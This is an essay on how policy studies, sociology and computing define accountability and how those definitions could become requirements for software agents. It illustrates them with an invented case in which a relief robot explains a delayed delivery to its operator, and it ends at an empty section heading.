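# Definitions of accountability in policy studies, sociology, management and computing, and their use as requirements for software agents

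## One word, several meanings, and why software designers need to choose

Most academic writers start from a definition of accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct to another. Political scientists study it between governments and the people they govern, and management researchers between employees and whoever appraises them. Sociologists find it in ordinary talk, where people constantly make their actions understandable to each other. Computer scientists use the word both for techniques that prove which machine in a network broke the rules and for programs that can explain what they did. These uses overlap but differ. Marcel Kaba reviewed 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone and found 113 distinct conceptions of it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites this variety as an obstacle to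 designing accountable systems.

A political theorist can leave the word "accountability" vague and argue about cases as they come up, but someone building a robot has to decide what it stores, whom it answers and what happens afterwards. Those decisions depend on which meaning of accountability the builder chooses. In Cranefield and Oren's view, researchers on autonomous software have mostly relied on intuition and have often left the word undefined.

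### A delivery that came hours late

Cranefield and Oren use an invented case. Several countries have sent robots and drones to an earthquake zone, where a human operator sets priorities and norms (a norm is a rule stating what a party must, may or must not do). Robot S1 has to bring supplies to zone X. Robot C3 has to rescue casualties in the same area, but the routes are narrow and S1 is in its way. Rescue ranks above supply, so S1 agrees to take another route, which will delay the delivery by an hour. On the new route it meets an obstacle that no map shows. A debris-clearing robot has to leave its own work to help, several more hours pass, and the wounded people in zone X get much worse.

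The operator asks S1 for an account, and S1 first supplies its path plan. When the operator asks why it didn't take the more direct route, S1 replies that C3 was there, and C3 confirms that it was carrying out a high-priority rescue. The operator accepts this and turns to the longer delay, asking why S1 didn't request a special aerial mapping mission, which might have revealed the obstacle. S1 answers that its norm reserves such missions for deliveries with a priority above 5 whose latest map is at least a day old. The delivery had a high enough priority, but its map was only two hours old.

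The operator imposes no penalty on S1. The operator cuts the norm's threshold for earthquakes from a day to an hour, sends a large drone to zone X with the urgent supplies, and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance checks so they can fly more often for a week. Some days later, several mapping drones stop working because they haven't been maintained, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

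In exchanges like these, the account-giver (other writers say actor, accountor or agent) is the party who must explain its conduct. The account-taker (forum, accountee or principal) is entitled to ask for this explanation, called the account, and to judge it. S1 is the account-giver and the operator is the account-taker, but once the supervisor steps in, the operator becomes an account-giver too. Consequences are anything that may happen to the account-giver after the judgement, and a sanction is a negative consequence that someone imposes deliberately.

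Whether S1 was accountable for the delay depends on the definition. S1 answered every question and had kept to its norm, but it had nothing to lose in the scenario. Some definitions, including the one that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), require an account-giver to be at least open to consequences. The new threshold is perhaps a consequence for S1, though an odd one, since it applied to every robot in the fleet and corrected a rule that S1 had not written. A reader who takes accountability to mean blame would hold whoever chose the one-day threshold accountable, not S1. The case is fictional, so it is no evidence that a real robot could answer this well, but it is useful for comparing definitions against the same facts.

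### Figures and stories

Part of the difficulty comes from the word's history. *Accountability as a Cultural Keyword* (Dubnick, 2014) traces "accountability" to the Old French *aconter* and the Latin *computare*, to count or calculate. Literally, an accountable person is someone who can produce a reckoning, and Dubnick concludes that nothing in the word's origins supports its present use as a standard of good conduct.

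The early English verb suggests that conclusion is too strong. The Middle English Dictionary's entry for *accǒunten* includes counting things and presenting an official statement of funds, but also telling a story, and explaining or justifying one's actions before conscience or God. Its quotations for this last sense begin around 1300, some decades before the oldest one for financial statements. A text of 1340 connects the two ideas by describing how whoever accounts rightly in confession has the debt cleared. Answering for one's deeds therefore seems to be about as old a meaning in English as keeping financial accounts.

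Bovens, Goodin and Schillemans (2014), in *The Oxford Handbook of Public Accountability*, treat counting and story-telling as two sides of accounting, which lists what matters, such as possessions, debts or promises, and gives a narrative about the list to somebody who can enforce obligations. They place the first use of the word "accountability" in its current sense in the Domesday books of William I, in 1085. That date is doubtful, and Domesday is a safer example of the practice than of the word. William launched the survey at a midwinter assembly in 1085, but scribes wrote Domesday Book itself in 1086–7, according to Baxter's reconstruction in *How and why was Domesday made?*. The surviving list of the survey's questions is in Latin. The Anglo-Norman Dictionary's earliest quotation for *acuntable* dates from 1348, and its earliest for being accountable *to* someone from 1353, though older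 uses may have been lost.

The Domesday survey is a good example of the practice. The commissioners asked who had held each manor under King Edward and who held it now, how many ploughs, mills and fisheries it had, what it had been worth and was worth now, and whether it could yield more. A second group of inspectors, from outside the district, then checked the first group's work and reported offenders to the king. Landholders who failed to account for land could forfeit it. These are accounts in the bookkeeping sense, with a definite question, a figure in reply and somebody to check it. Even so, the figures started arguments, and the checking took place in crowded shire courts where rival claimants disputed who held what. Bovens adds that while William called his subjects to account, "accountability" today mostly refers to citizens calling the authorities to account.

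Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, whose 1987 book on public services Cranefield and Oren summarise, trace the two kinds of account to two different institutions. Political accountability began in Athens, where elected officials defended their actions ten times a year before an assembly of citizens, which then voted on whether it still had confidence in them. An official who lost the vote could face a jury, and then exile or death. Managerial accountability began with the auditing of stewards, who ran estates on an owner's behalf and had to show that their books were true. Auditors had clear standards to apply, but the assembly did not, because citizens could disagree about what counted as right or justified, so officials had to persuade them.

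The contrast between kinds of account is sound, but it is weaker as history, because Athenian officials and stewards both had to give figures and reasons. Faraguna shows in *Magistrates' Accountability and Epigraphic Documents* that the scrutiny Athenian officials faced at the end of their term already had two stages in the fifth century BC, an audit of the money and an examination of conduct in office. A text of about 1270, quoted in the Anglo-Norman Dictionary under *acuntur*, requires the steward to answer to the auditors for acts and commands.

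Anyone with access to S1's stored records can check that its map was two hours old. People can disagree about whether a map that old is good enough to drive by after an earthquake, when the ground may have shifted since it was made. S1 answered that question by citing its norm. The operator accepted the reply as an explanation but still decided that the norm was wrong.

### Responsibility, answerability, transparency and liability

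Writers on accountability often treat four related words as synonyms for it. Translation adds to the confusion because, as Bovens notes, French, German, Dutch, Japanese and other languages have no exact equivalent and do not distinguish accountability from responsibility.

Responsibility has two senses. A party has forward-looking responsibility for a task it still has to do, as S1 did for the delivery from the moment it received the mission. A party has backward-looking responsibility for a past outcome that others attribute to it. S1's first lost hour is fairly easy to attribute, since S1 gave way to C3 under the operator's own priorities. The later hours could be attributed to the obstacle, the drones whose map did not show it, the norm, or S1's decision to rely on that map. Blame depends not only on the cause but also on what each party knew, intended and was able to do. A party can also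 be responsible without being accountable, because accountability requires a second party with a claim to an explanation. Dubnick imagines a passenger who leaves a seat empty on a bus between two strangers, who then meet and marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will call the passenger to account for it.

Answerability is the duty to answer that second party's questions about past conduct, and it is the part of accountability clearest in S1. Many writers regard it as the core of the concept but disagree about whether it is enough. Jonathan Fox, in Cranefield and Oren's summary, calls answerability without any power to sanction or compensate "soft" accountability, and keeps "hard" accountability for cases where that power exists.

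Suppose now that S1 had posted its route and the age of its map to a public log throughout the mission. That would have been transparency, the availability of information about conduct, whether or not anyone may demand an explanation. Bovens counts transparency as a precondition of accountability and no more, since information can lie open without any particular body examining it. Readers of the log would have seen an old route abandoned, a new one chosen and no request for mapping. They could have drawn the wrong conclusion about why, and S1 would have had no duty to correct them. (Usage varies here too. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell applies "transparency" to the duty to explain one's actions, which is close to what others call answerability.)

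Liability is exposure to consequences under a rule, most often a legal one. A party can be liable without anyone asking for its reasons, as with a fixed fine for late delivery. If the wounded in zone X sued for the harm the delay caused, the natural defendants would be the people or organisations that own and deploy the robots, and the scenario includes no law under which S1 itself could pay. Cranefield and Oren also use the word more loosely, for the account-taker's finding that the account-giver is at fault. In their example, a contractor followed every safety regulation and so has no case to answer, but the tribunal still recommends new safety procedures. S1 is in the same position, because it kept to its norm and the norm changed anyway. An accountability process can therefore lead to a new norm without finding anyone liable.

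### What a specification has to settle

The robots in the relief operation are, or carry, software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of goals. An ordinary program follows a fixed sequence of steps. S1 had the goal of delivering supplies and worked out how to do so when the first route closed. Several such programs interacting, with or without people among them, make up a multi-agent system. In a closed system, one team designs every part and can fix in advance who reports what to whom. The relief fleet is an open system, with machines from different countries that work in different ways. Later in the scenario, a mapping drone falls out of the sky on a cold day, a failure no one had foreseen having to explain. Its battery check ignored temperature, probably because designers in a warm country had left it out.

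Before a team builds or buys software, it normally writes a requirement specification, a list of conditions precise enough to test. "S1 shall be accountable for late deliveries" is too vague, because two testers could watch the whole exchange between S1 and the operator and disagree about whether S1 passed. A testable requirement would be "for every route it chooses, S1 stores the age of the map it used, and reports it when the operator asks". A tester can run a simulated mission, ask S1 how old the map was and check the reply against the map's actual age.

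The second condition is testable because it covers so little. It comes from the bookkeeping side of accountability, and its natural extension is a complete and reliable trace, meaning the stored record of what a software agent observed, considered, decided and did. A designer who thinks of accountability as justification needs more than a trace. Because a human operator will rarely have time to read all of it, S1 must select the few facts that bear on the operator's question and offer them as reasons. Cranefield and Oren leave open how a program should select these facts and what makes a trace complete enough. Even a perfect trace is not enough for a designer who thinks accountability requires sanctions. That designer must also give S1 something it can lose and a way to take that possible loss into account when it plans.

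### Accountability for software and accountability of software

People who ask for accountable AI may mean either of two things. One is that people and organisations should answer for the software they build and use. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2018) describes researchers and the public pressing companies about biases that a system has picked up from its training data. There, the companies are the account-givers and the account is about the software. In the relief case, such questions would go to the operator, the engineers who wrote S1's route planner, and whoever wrote the norm on mapping requests.

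The other is that a software agent could itself give accounts or demand them. The 2018 paper addresses this possibility and ends with a proposed list of requirements for such software. Cranefield and Oren returned to the question in 2026.

The two meanings lead to different designs. The first may require only a trace that human investigators can read, so S1 would never have to answer a question. The second requires S1 to understand what the operator is asking and handle follow-up questions. Meeting the second can also help with the first, because S1's reply about its norm is what an investigator would need to find the person who set the threshold.

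Cranefield and colleagues consider whether the second kind of accountability merely satisfies a human desire to feel empowered, in which case software that deals only with other software could do without it. They answer that it helps the system as a whole by motivating good performance, letting one party monitor and control another, and spreading better plans and norms after a failure. The relief case illustrates the spreading of norms, since every robot got the new threshold. It offers less support for the claim about motivation, which depends on a software agent weighing the questions and sanctions it might face before it acts. The story doesn't show S1 doing this.

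To demand an account, an agent must also be able to judge when a failure is worth an inquiry. In Cranefield and Oren's example, a taxi reaches the airport 31 minutes late. If the passenger has missed an expensive flight, holding the driver to account may bring some compensation, but in many cases the time and effort would outweigh anything the passenger could gain. S1 could reasonably have asked the mapping drones why a two-hour-old map lacked an obstacle big enough to stop a delivery, but in the scenario only the operator and the supervisor ask questions.

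## Policy studies: a duty to answer to someone who can judge

The exchange between S1 and its operator is like a parliamentary hearing, in which one party explains what it did and another asks questions and then passes judgement. Policy scholars mostly define accountability by this pattern, but they disagree about how much of it is required, and above all about whether the questioner must also be able to punish.

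### Seven conditions and three stages

Bovens wrote his 2007 definition to help find out which officials and agencies of the European Union were accountable at all, and to whom. For that he needed a test that a relationship could pass or fail. With "account-giver" and "account-taker" in place of his "actor" and "forum", the test has seven conditions:

1. There is a relationship between an account-giver and an account-taker.
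2. The account-giver has an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. its conduct.
5. The account-taker can ask questions
6. and pass judgement.
7. The account-giver may face consequences.

Either party can be a person or an organisation, so account-takers can include ministers, journalists, courts and audit offices. An account-taker need not have given the account-giver its powers. Parliament has delegated authority to a minister, which makes parliament the principal and the minister the agent in principal-agent theory, the study of how one party can control another that acts on its behalf. But a court has delegated no authority to the agency whose decision it reviews, and a professional association has delegated none to the doctors it disciplines. Bovens counts all of these relationships as accountability.

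The obligation can also be formal, informal or self-imposed. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption. An informal obligation might arise at a press conference, and Bovens also allows an organisation to impose an obligation on itself by volunteering for an audit. The voluntary audit is hard to fit with the second condition. Bovens insists that an account-giver must not be free to give whatever account it likes, but an organisation that volunteers for an audit may be able to call it off.

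Account-giving has three stages. In the information stage, the account-giver supplies data about its tasks, results or procedures, and often has to add reasons after a failure. In the debate stage, the account-taker questions whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. In the judgement stage, the account-taker approves or condemns the conduct, and consequences may follow. S1's path plan belongs to the information stage. The operator's questions about the direct route and the mapping mission belong to the debate stage, and the operator makes a judgement by accepting S1's reasons.

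A relationship can pass this test and still do little to restrain anyone. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) describes Thomas Schillemans's study of boards that oversee independent public agencies. Agency directors felt they had to give the boards plenty of information, were available to discuss it, and thought they could not ignore the boards' judgement because the boards had links to the minister. The arrangement therefore qualified as accountability, but its effects were mixed. The boards asked difficult questions about new policies and the agencies took their advice seriously, but board members often came to share the agency's view and provided few checks on it.

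### What the definition leaves out

Transparency alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, nor does issuing propaganda or instructions to the public. He also excludes participation and responsiveness, which the European Commission's 2001 white paper on governance tended to conflate with accountability. The Commission wanted to make the EU more accountable by consulting more groups. Consultation gives people a say before a decision is made, and responsiveness means adapting policy to what they need or prefer. Both may make a policy more legitimate without requiring anyone to justify past conduct to someone who can judge it.

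Accountability is sometimes hard to distinguish from policy-making. Some parliamentary committees require ministers to explain, before a meeting in Brussels, what position they intend to take there, and an unconvinced committee may force a minister to change it. Such a minister seems to meet all seven conditions, since none of them mentions the past. Bovens says separately that accountability is retrospective, but concedes that the distinction can be hard to make in practice. The same difficulty would arise if S1 had to defend its new route to the operator before taking it. By Bovens's definition, that defence would be an input into a decision, and S1 would become accountable for the route only after driving it.

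Control is a wider idea than accountability. The political scientist Arthur Lupia calls an agent accountable if the principal can exercise control over it. Bovens accepts that accountability is one form of control, but objects that orders, laws and financial incentives all direct people's conduct without requiring them to explain themselves. Accountability also works in advance, because officials who expect awkward questions may adjust their policies to avoid them.

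The Australian political scientist Richard Mulgan, in *'Accountability'*, had already complained that the word was spreading well beyond its core sense of being called to account for one's actions. He identified four extensions: to officials' inner sense of duty, to institutions that control officials without questioning them, to ways of making officials follow public wishes, and to democratic discussion among citizens in which nobody has to answer for anything. These extensions are understandable, since all four subjects are close to accountability proper, but Mulgan worried that they draw attention away from scrutiny by outsiders. Without that scrutiny, an official who consults only a sense of duty chooses both the questions and the standard for the answers.

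### A good quality or an arrangement

People often mean it as praise when they call an official accountable. Bovens later called this sense accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act in an open, fair and responsive way. His own definition describes a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call the official to account. He finds the first sense especially common in American debate, and the second in Britain, Australia, Canada and continental Europe. A corrupt minister is subject to the mechanism without having the virtue if parliament questions him every week and can dismiss him. A conscientious official can have the virtue even if nobody can question him.

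Accountability as a virtue is difficult to define, because standards of good conduct differ between roles, countries and periods. Lenahan O'Connell, cited by Bovens, finds accountability wherever public services are good, cheap and courteous. Politicians sometimes use the word with even less meaning. Dubnick found "accountability" in the titles of 50 to 70 bills proposed in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. Most of these bills hardly used the word again, let alone defined it.

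Even so, the charity One World Trust turned the virtue into a checklist. Every year it assessed 30 powerful international organisations on transparency, participation, evaluation and complaint handling. Under transparency, for example, it checked whether an organisation answered requests for information by a deadline, gave reasons for refusing them and allowed appeals. A tester could check these things. However, the charity was assessing organisations' capability to be accountable, and an organisation with excellent procedures can still behave badly. The virtue also extends well beyond what Bovens counts as the mechanism, since the checklist includes participation.

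Researchers who study accountability as a virtue treat it as a result to be explained and ask what makes officials behave well. Those who study it as a mechanism treat it as a possible cause and look for its effects, which may be bad. Some have found an "accountability trap", in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying the people who scrutinize them without getting better at their work.

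Bovens illustrates the distinction with a debate about the duties of civil servants, held between 1936 and 1941 by the political scientists Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich. Both wrote of "responsibility", which they used in a sense that largely overlaps with what is now called accountability. Finer put obedience to the elected government first: "the first commandment is, Subservience!" Friedrich wanted civil servants to respond to "commonly felt needs and wants". In his final reply, Finer complained that Friedrich was relying on a *sense* of responsibility, backed by little more than loyalty to professional standards. Finer used the word to mean an arrangement for correcting and punishing officials, up to dismissal.

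According to Bovens, the two men were partly talking about different things, and their positions complement each other. An account-taker needs some idea of good conduct to judge officials, and standards of good conduct mean little if nobody can call officials to account for breaking them. This conceptual point is sound, but it leaves much of their disagreement unresolved. If a minister gave an order that a civil servant believed to be harmful, Finer and Friedrich would still give different advice. S1 faced a mild version of this problem when its norm ruled out a mapping mission. It was right to obey by Finer's standard, but by Friedrich's it should probably have warned the operator that a two-hour-old map could be dangerously out of date after an earthquake, even though no rule required the warning.

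### Lindberg's five conditions, and the puppet

Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, has little patience with Bovens's definition. He grants that the "Utrecht School", as he calls Bovens and his colleagues, has become very influential in European work on public administration and law. But in his view it offers nothing new and is merely "reinventing the wheel and giving it a new name". His own version of the old idea also has a list of conditions, all of them necessary:

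1. There is an account-giver.
2. There is an area of activity, or domain, for which it must account.
3. There is an account-taker.
4. The account-taker has the right to make the account-giver inform it about decisions in that domain, and explain or justify them.
5. The account-taker has the right to sanction the account-giver for failing to do so.

Lindberg's definition overlaps heavily with Bovens's, and his charge of renaming is partly fair, but it goes too far when applied to the account-taker. Lindberg keeps the words "principal" and "agent", and his timeline of accountability begins when the principal transfers decision-making power to the agent. But one of his own examples is the ombudsman, an official who investigates public bodies without having transferred any power to them. A neutral word such as "forum" avoids this difficulty. Lindberg also accuses the Utrecht School of misunderstanding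 "sanction" to mean only punishment, but he then explains his fifth condition as a right to punish.

Lindberg's most useful addition is the requirement that an account-giver have discretion. He holds that a puppet acting as an extension of someone else's will cannot properly be held accountable, because it has made no decisions to explain. He cites Edmund Burke, who told voters in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his industry, and betrayed them if he gave up that judgement to their opinion. Bovens does not include this condition. His requirement that account-givers explain their "conduct" could cover a clerk who applies a fixed table of fees, whereas Lindberg would probably send questions about the fees to whoever drew up the table.

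This is also why Lindberg separates accountability from responsiveness. Judges have to explain their decisions, but a judge who rules as the government or the public wishes is doing the job badly.

It is unclear how much discretion an account-giver needs, but the second condition limits the question to a particular domain. An official can be accountable for choosing a contractor but not for a budget that somebody else fixed. Lindberg adds that there must be standards for judging the account-giver and some evidence of what it did. He denies that landlords are accountable to their serfs, even when the serfs regularly extract favours from them, because serfs can seldom demand an explanation and have few means of checking one. If the landlord runs for office and makes campaign promises, the serfs become voters and can judge him against those promises.

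Lindberg then sorts the many kinds of accountability in the literature along three dimensions. The source of control is internal if the account-taker belongs to the same organisation as the account-giver, and external if not. The strength of control depends on how much detail the account-taker can demand and how much influence it has. The direction of control is upward when shareholders question executives, downward when managers question their staff, and horizontal between equals. Combining the two sources, two strengths and three directions gives twelve types.

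| Source and strength of control | Upward | Downward | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, high | Business | Bureaucratic | Audit |
| Internal, low | Client to patron | Patron to client | Peer or professional |
| External, high | Representative | Fiscal | Legal |
| External, low | Societal | Political | Reputational |

Some of Lindberg's labels are unusual. He uses "political" accountability to mean politicians' rather weak control over a large bureaucracy, and "representative" accountability to mean voters' stronger control over politicians. "Societal" accountability is pressure from the media and civil society. The categories aren't entirely separate, since he says that fiscal and legal accountability can run either downwards or horizontally.

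The types in the table differ in kind, so what researchers learn about one may not hold for another. For example, reformers have tried to improve public services by giving users the kind of influence that shareholders have over a company. But shareholders are united by an interest in profit, while the users of a service want different things and have less power. Applying the rules of financial auditing to a fleet of rescue robots would require care for similar reasons, because an auditor checks figures against detailed regulations, and much of what a rescue robot has to decide is not in any regulation.

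### Who may punish, and for what

In many countries an ombudsman can demand documents and explanations from a public body but cannot fine it or dismiss its staff. The body still seems at least partly accountable to the ombudsman, so ombudsmen are a good test case for scholars' claims about sanctions.

The political scientist Andreas Schedler defines accountability as answerability combined with enforcement, the capacity to punish officials who have violated their duties. An account-taker therefore needs power over the conduct itself. The ombudsman lacks this power, so the definition excludes it if applied strictly. But Schedler treats information, justification and punishment as matters of degree and is willing to speak of accountability when one or two of them are missing, which allows the ombudsman to count. This looser use is open to Lindberg's general objection to loose definitions, that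 once one element may be absent, it is hard to say why two or three may not.

Lindberg sets a lower but firmer requirement. The account-taker must be able to punish a refusal to explain, but need not be able to punish the decision itself. An ombudsman meets this requirement because the office can take a body to court for withholding information or reasons. So does an elected politician who can demand a full explanation from a civil servant but may not demote one who has kept to the rules. If officials could not be punished for refusing to explain, they would disclose only what suited them. The drawback is that an agency could waste its entire budget, explain the waste promptly and in full, and count as accountable even if nobody could do anything about the waste.

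Bovens agrees that the possibility of sanctions separates accountability from merely providing information. But he uses "consequences" in his definition, partly because "sanctions" sounds formal and legal and would exclude the ombudsman. He also wants to allow for rewards, since account-takers often approve of what they find. The consequences need not come from the account-taker. An ombudsman fits his definition because other people may act on the findings. After the ombudsman exposes mismanagement and recommends improvements, parliament can put pressure on the minister, who can put pressure on the head of the agency.

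Almost anything can count as a consequence under the seventh condition, which weakens it. Besides fines and dismissals, Bovens lists career damage from bad publicity, and even having to answer in front of television cameras. If being questioned in public is itself a consequence, any public hearing meets the condition automatically, and the condition can exclude only hearings held in private.

Jonathan Fox gives another reason to doubt that publicity is enough. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, he argues that transparency works through shame, so the shameless may have little to fear from exposure. An ombudsman who can only publish findings would provide what Fox calls "soft" accountability. Together with a court or parliament that is ready to act on those findings, the ombudsman would come closer to providing the "hard" form. Fox also distinguishes "clear"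 from "opaque" transparency. A body can release many documents that reveal little about how it behaves, so publishing information doesn't guarantee even soft accountability.

Finally, some scholars require no sanctions. Catalina Smulovitz and Enrique Peruzzotti omit them from their concept of "societal" accountability, in which citizens' groups and journalists press officials for explanations. The ombudsman easily meets this definition, but so might anyone who writes to a minister and receives a reply. Lindberg objects that, under such a definition, officials hold themselves to account only as much as they like.

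Lindberg has trouble keeping to his own rule, however. All twelve of his types are supposed to meet all five conditions. One of them is societal accountability, yet he describes its account-takers as more or less self-appointed and says their "right" to an explanation rests on voluntary action. They can punish silence only by drawing attention to it. Lindberg must therefore either count exposure as a sanction, which brings him close to Bovens's informal consequences, or remove the type from his table. His rule works best where the account-taker has legal powers, as the ombudsman usually does.

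### Five demands on ICANN

Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, does not choose a single meaning. He treats accountability as having five dimensions, each of which amounts to a different question about an organisation:

- **Transparency:** does it reveal and explain what it has done?
- **Liability:** does it face consequences for its performance?
- **Controllability:** does it do what its principal wants?
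- **Responsibility:** does it follow the rules? (This is narrower than the usual sense of the word.)
- **Responsiveness:** does it meet the needs and demands of the people it serves?

An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another, and sometimes it has to. Koppell studied ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which administers the internet's address directory and was then about four years old and already heavily criticised. It worked under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, but internet users, foreign governments and companies that sold domain names also had expectations of it. Doing what the Department wanted would make ICANN controllable, but unresponsive wherever users wanted something else. Similarly, if a principal asks for something that an organisation's legal mandate forbids, the organisation has to fail on either controllability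 or responsibility. Koppell calls the result "multiple accountabilities disorder", in which conflicting expectations of what it means to be accountable make the organisation less effective.

Bovens objects that this scheme's five dimensions are themselves vague and have no common scale. He considers transparency a means to accountability, and responsiveness a standard for evaluating conduct. He may be right about the word, but that wouldn't have helped ICANN, because users who want an organisation to serve them will still want it to, whether or not scholars call this accountability.

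Bovens calls a related problem "many eyes". Public bodies answer to politicians, courts, auditors, professional colleagues and the public, who ask for different information and apply different criteria. A hospital could satisfy its auditors with a decision that its doctors' professional association condemns. Koppell's disorder can occur even with a single account-taker who wants the organisation both to follow the rules and to give people what they need.

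S1 shows how this might happen to a machine. It explained itself and followed its norm on mapping missions, so it does well on transparency and responsibility. It failed on responsiveness, because the wounded people in zone X did not get the supplies they needed. The norm's threshold was partly to blame, so in this case following the rule conflicted with meeting the need. A specification that required S1 to be accountable in all five ways would need a rule for which one takes priority when they conflict.

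The purposes of accountability can also conflict. Bovens notes that an inquiry can help an organisation learn from its mistakes, but only if it is fairly safe for everyone involved, because people who fear blame become defensive. An inquiry meant to prevent abuses of power needs to be more threatening. The operator's questioning of S1 looks like an inquiry meant for learning, since it ended in a new threshold and no penalty.

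### What each definition implies for S1

Bovens had officials and organisations in mind, but if a robot can also be an account-giver, S1 easily meets the first six of his conditions. It owed the operator an explanation of its own conduct and gave one. The operator asked further questions and reached a judgement.

The seventh condition is less certain. The operator imposed no penalty, but Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he counts an account-taker's power to block or amend the account-giver's decisions among them. The operator used that kind of power by giving the urgent delivery to a drone. On a generous reading, S1 was therefore accountable for the delay. On a stricter reading, reassigning the delivery was a consequence for the mission and not for S1, which only provided information to someone who could do nothing to it.

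Bovens would also ask whether the operator was questioning the right party. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders can't easily tell whom to hold accountable, which he calls the problem of "many hands". An account-taker can deal with the organisation as a whole, question only the person at the top, hold any member accountable for everything, or judge each member by their own contribution. He considers the last option the fairest. In the relief fleet, the operator would then question the mapping drones and whoever wrote the norm as well as S1, and assign each a share of the responsibility for the delay.

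Lindberg's definition treats each domain of S1's conduct separately. S1 worked out its own route, so it had discretion there and can be asked why it drove where it did. It had much less discretion over mapping missions, because its norm did not allow one. In that domain S1 was close to what Lindberg calls a puppet, and whoever chose the threshold should give the account. The norm still provided a standard for judging S1, and the age of the map was evidence that S1 had kept to it.

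Lindberg's fifth condition is the remaining obstacle for the route. It requires the operator to have a right to punish S1 for refusing to answer, and the scenario mentions no such right. Perhaps the operator could have withdrawn S1 from service, though whether that would punish a machine is debatable. S1's full and prompt answers don't settle whether the condition is met, because it concerns what the operator could have done if S1 had refused.

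Both definitions fit the operator much better than S1. The operator had discretion over the maintenance schedule, had to answer to a supervisor for changing it, and could presumably have been fired.

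## Sociology: making conduct intelligible to other people

Most policy scholars assume that someone is entitled to an explanation, though they disagree about sanctions. Harold Garfinkel, the American sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, used "accountable" in a more basic sense, for activities that other people can recognise for what they are. Ethnomethodologists study the methods ordinary people use to make their activities recognisable in this way. In this sense, S1 could be accountable before the operator asked it anything, as long as a bystander who saw it stop, let C3 through and turn round could understand that it was giving way.

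### Conduct that others can see and report

Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, calls conduct accountable when it is "observable-and-reportable", meaning that other members of the setting can see what someone is doing and could say what it is. In a bus queue, for example, people stand so that a newcomer can see where the line ends, and the newcomer shows that they have understood by standing behind the last person. Nobody has asked for an explanation, but anyone there could give one, and others will soon object if someone walks straight to the front. Every action is accountable in this sense, but Lehn (2017) notes in *Ethnomethodology* that people rarely have to explain themselves aloud, because shocks and crises are exceptional.

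Much of what people understand in conversation goes unsaid. Garfinkel asked students to report an ordinary conversation by writing what the parties said on the left of a page and what they understood on the right. One student had told his wife that their four-year-old son had managed to put a penny in a parking meter "without being picked up". She asked whether he had taken the boy to the record store. Her question makes sense only to someone who can infer that the father had parked somewhere with his son, and who knows that he had an errand at the store. Garfinkel then asked the students for more and more detail in the right-hand column. When he told them to assume that he would know only what they had literally written, they gave up and said the task was impossible, because whatever they added needed explaining too.

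He also wanted to show that people insist on leaving these things unsaid. He used a breaching experiment, in which the experimenter breaks an unspoken expectation and observes the reaction. Students began an ordinary conversation with a friend or acquaintance and, without hinting that anything was unusual, insisted that the other person clarify commonplace remarks. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five such encounters. In one, a woman told a member of her car pool that she had had a flat tyre, and the student asked, "What do you mean, you had a flat tire?" She looked stunned, then answered angrily that a flat tyre was a flat tyre and that the question was crazy. A husband who said he was tired had to specify whether he meant his muscles or his bones. When his wife then asked which old films he was talking about, he told her to drop dead. One student's fiancée answered patiently for a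 minute and a half, then became agitated and hid her face behind a magazine.

Although nobody in these conversations had authority over anyone else or had opened an inquiry, the friends punished the students at once with irritation, silence or questions about their health. This is weak evidence by the standards of a modern experiment, because the students wrote up their own encounters, Garfinkel printed excerpts he considered typical, and nobody compared the reactions with those to other kinds of annoying persistence. The reports show convincingly that people expect to be understood without spelling everything out, but they can't show how strong the expectation is or how much it varies.

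A robot that takes language literally could easily repeat the experiment by accident. When one friend said "Hurry or we will be late", the student asked what he meant by late, and from what point of view. If S1 had responded to the operator's question about the delay with similar questions, the operator would probably have concluded that S1 was broken. To be accountable in Garfinkel's sense, S1 has to work out from the situation what the operator already knows and what they want to find out.

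### Why the clinic's files were "bad"

A designer might hope to avoid this difficulty by storing everything and letting investigators interpret it later. In "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter of the *Studies*, Garfinkel and his colleague Egon Bittner describe a similar attempt to find out from case files how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The files gave the patient's age in about nine cases out of ten, but occupation and education in only about a third. They had little or no information on many questions about applicants' dealings with the staff.

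The staff had reasons for keeping such patchy files. Paperwork took time away from patients, and nobody could say which details a stranger would want years later. Clinicians also knew that somebody might use the files to judge their work. They were writing for colleagues who already knew the clinic, the kind of patient and often the author of the note, so a few words were enough.

Garfinkel contrasts two ways of reading such a file. A researcher reads it as an actuarial record and expects enough detail to count and compare cases. Clinic staff could read it as the record of a contract between clinic and patient, and use it to show, if asked, that each side had treated the other properly. Brief notes suited the staff because such notes let them explain the case in whatever way a later question required. Filling in the forms more diligently would therefore not have solved the researchers' problem,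 and might have made the files less useful to the clinic.

Archivists have also questioned whether records are impartial. *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'* (Trace, 2002) describes the traditional view that they are, because people create them as a by-product of action, with no thought of posterity. Critics had by then been attacking that view for a decade. In a more recent example, Anthropology News reports that the companies that make American electronic health records built the list of a patient's current diagnoses around billing codes, and that payment rules now strongly influence how doctors understand their patients. A doctor who wants to know why a colleague chose a treatment therefore has to start from a list designed for billing.

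Some of the clinic's reasons don't apply to S1, which doesn't get bored with forms and presumably has no reputation to protect, but unforeseen questions are still a problem. Engineers who expect questions about routes and map ages will make S1 store those. If the designers of the drone that crashed in the cold never thought of temperature, they probably didn't make it log temperature. Storing everything would help, despite its drawbacks, but investigators would still need to know the fleet well enough to interpret the records, which is the kind of knowledge the clinic's researchers lacked.

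### Excuses and justifications

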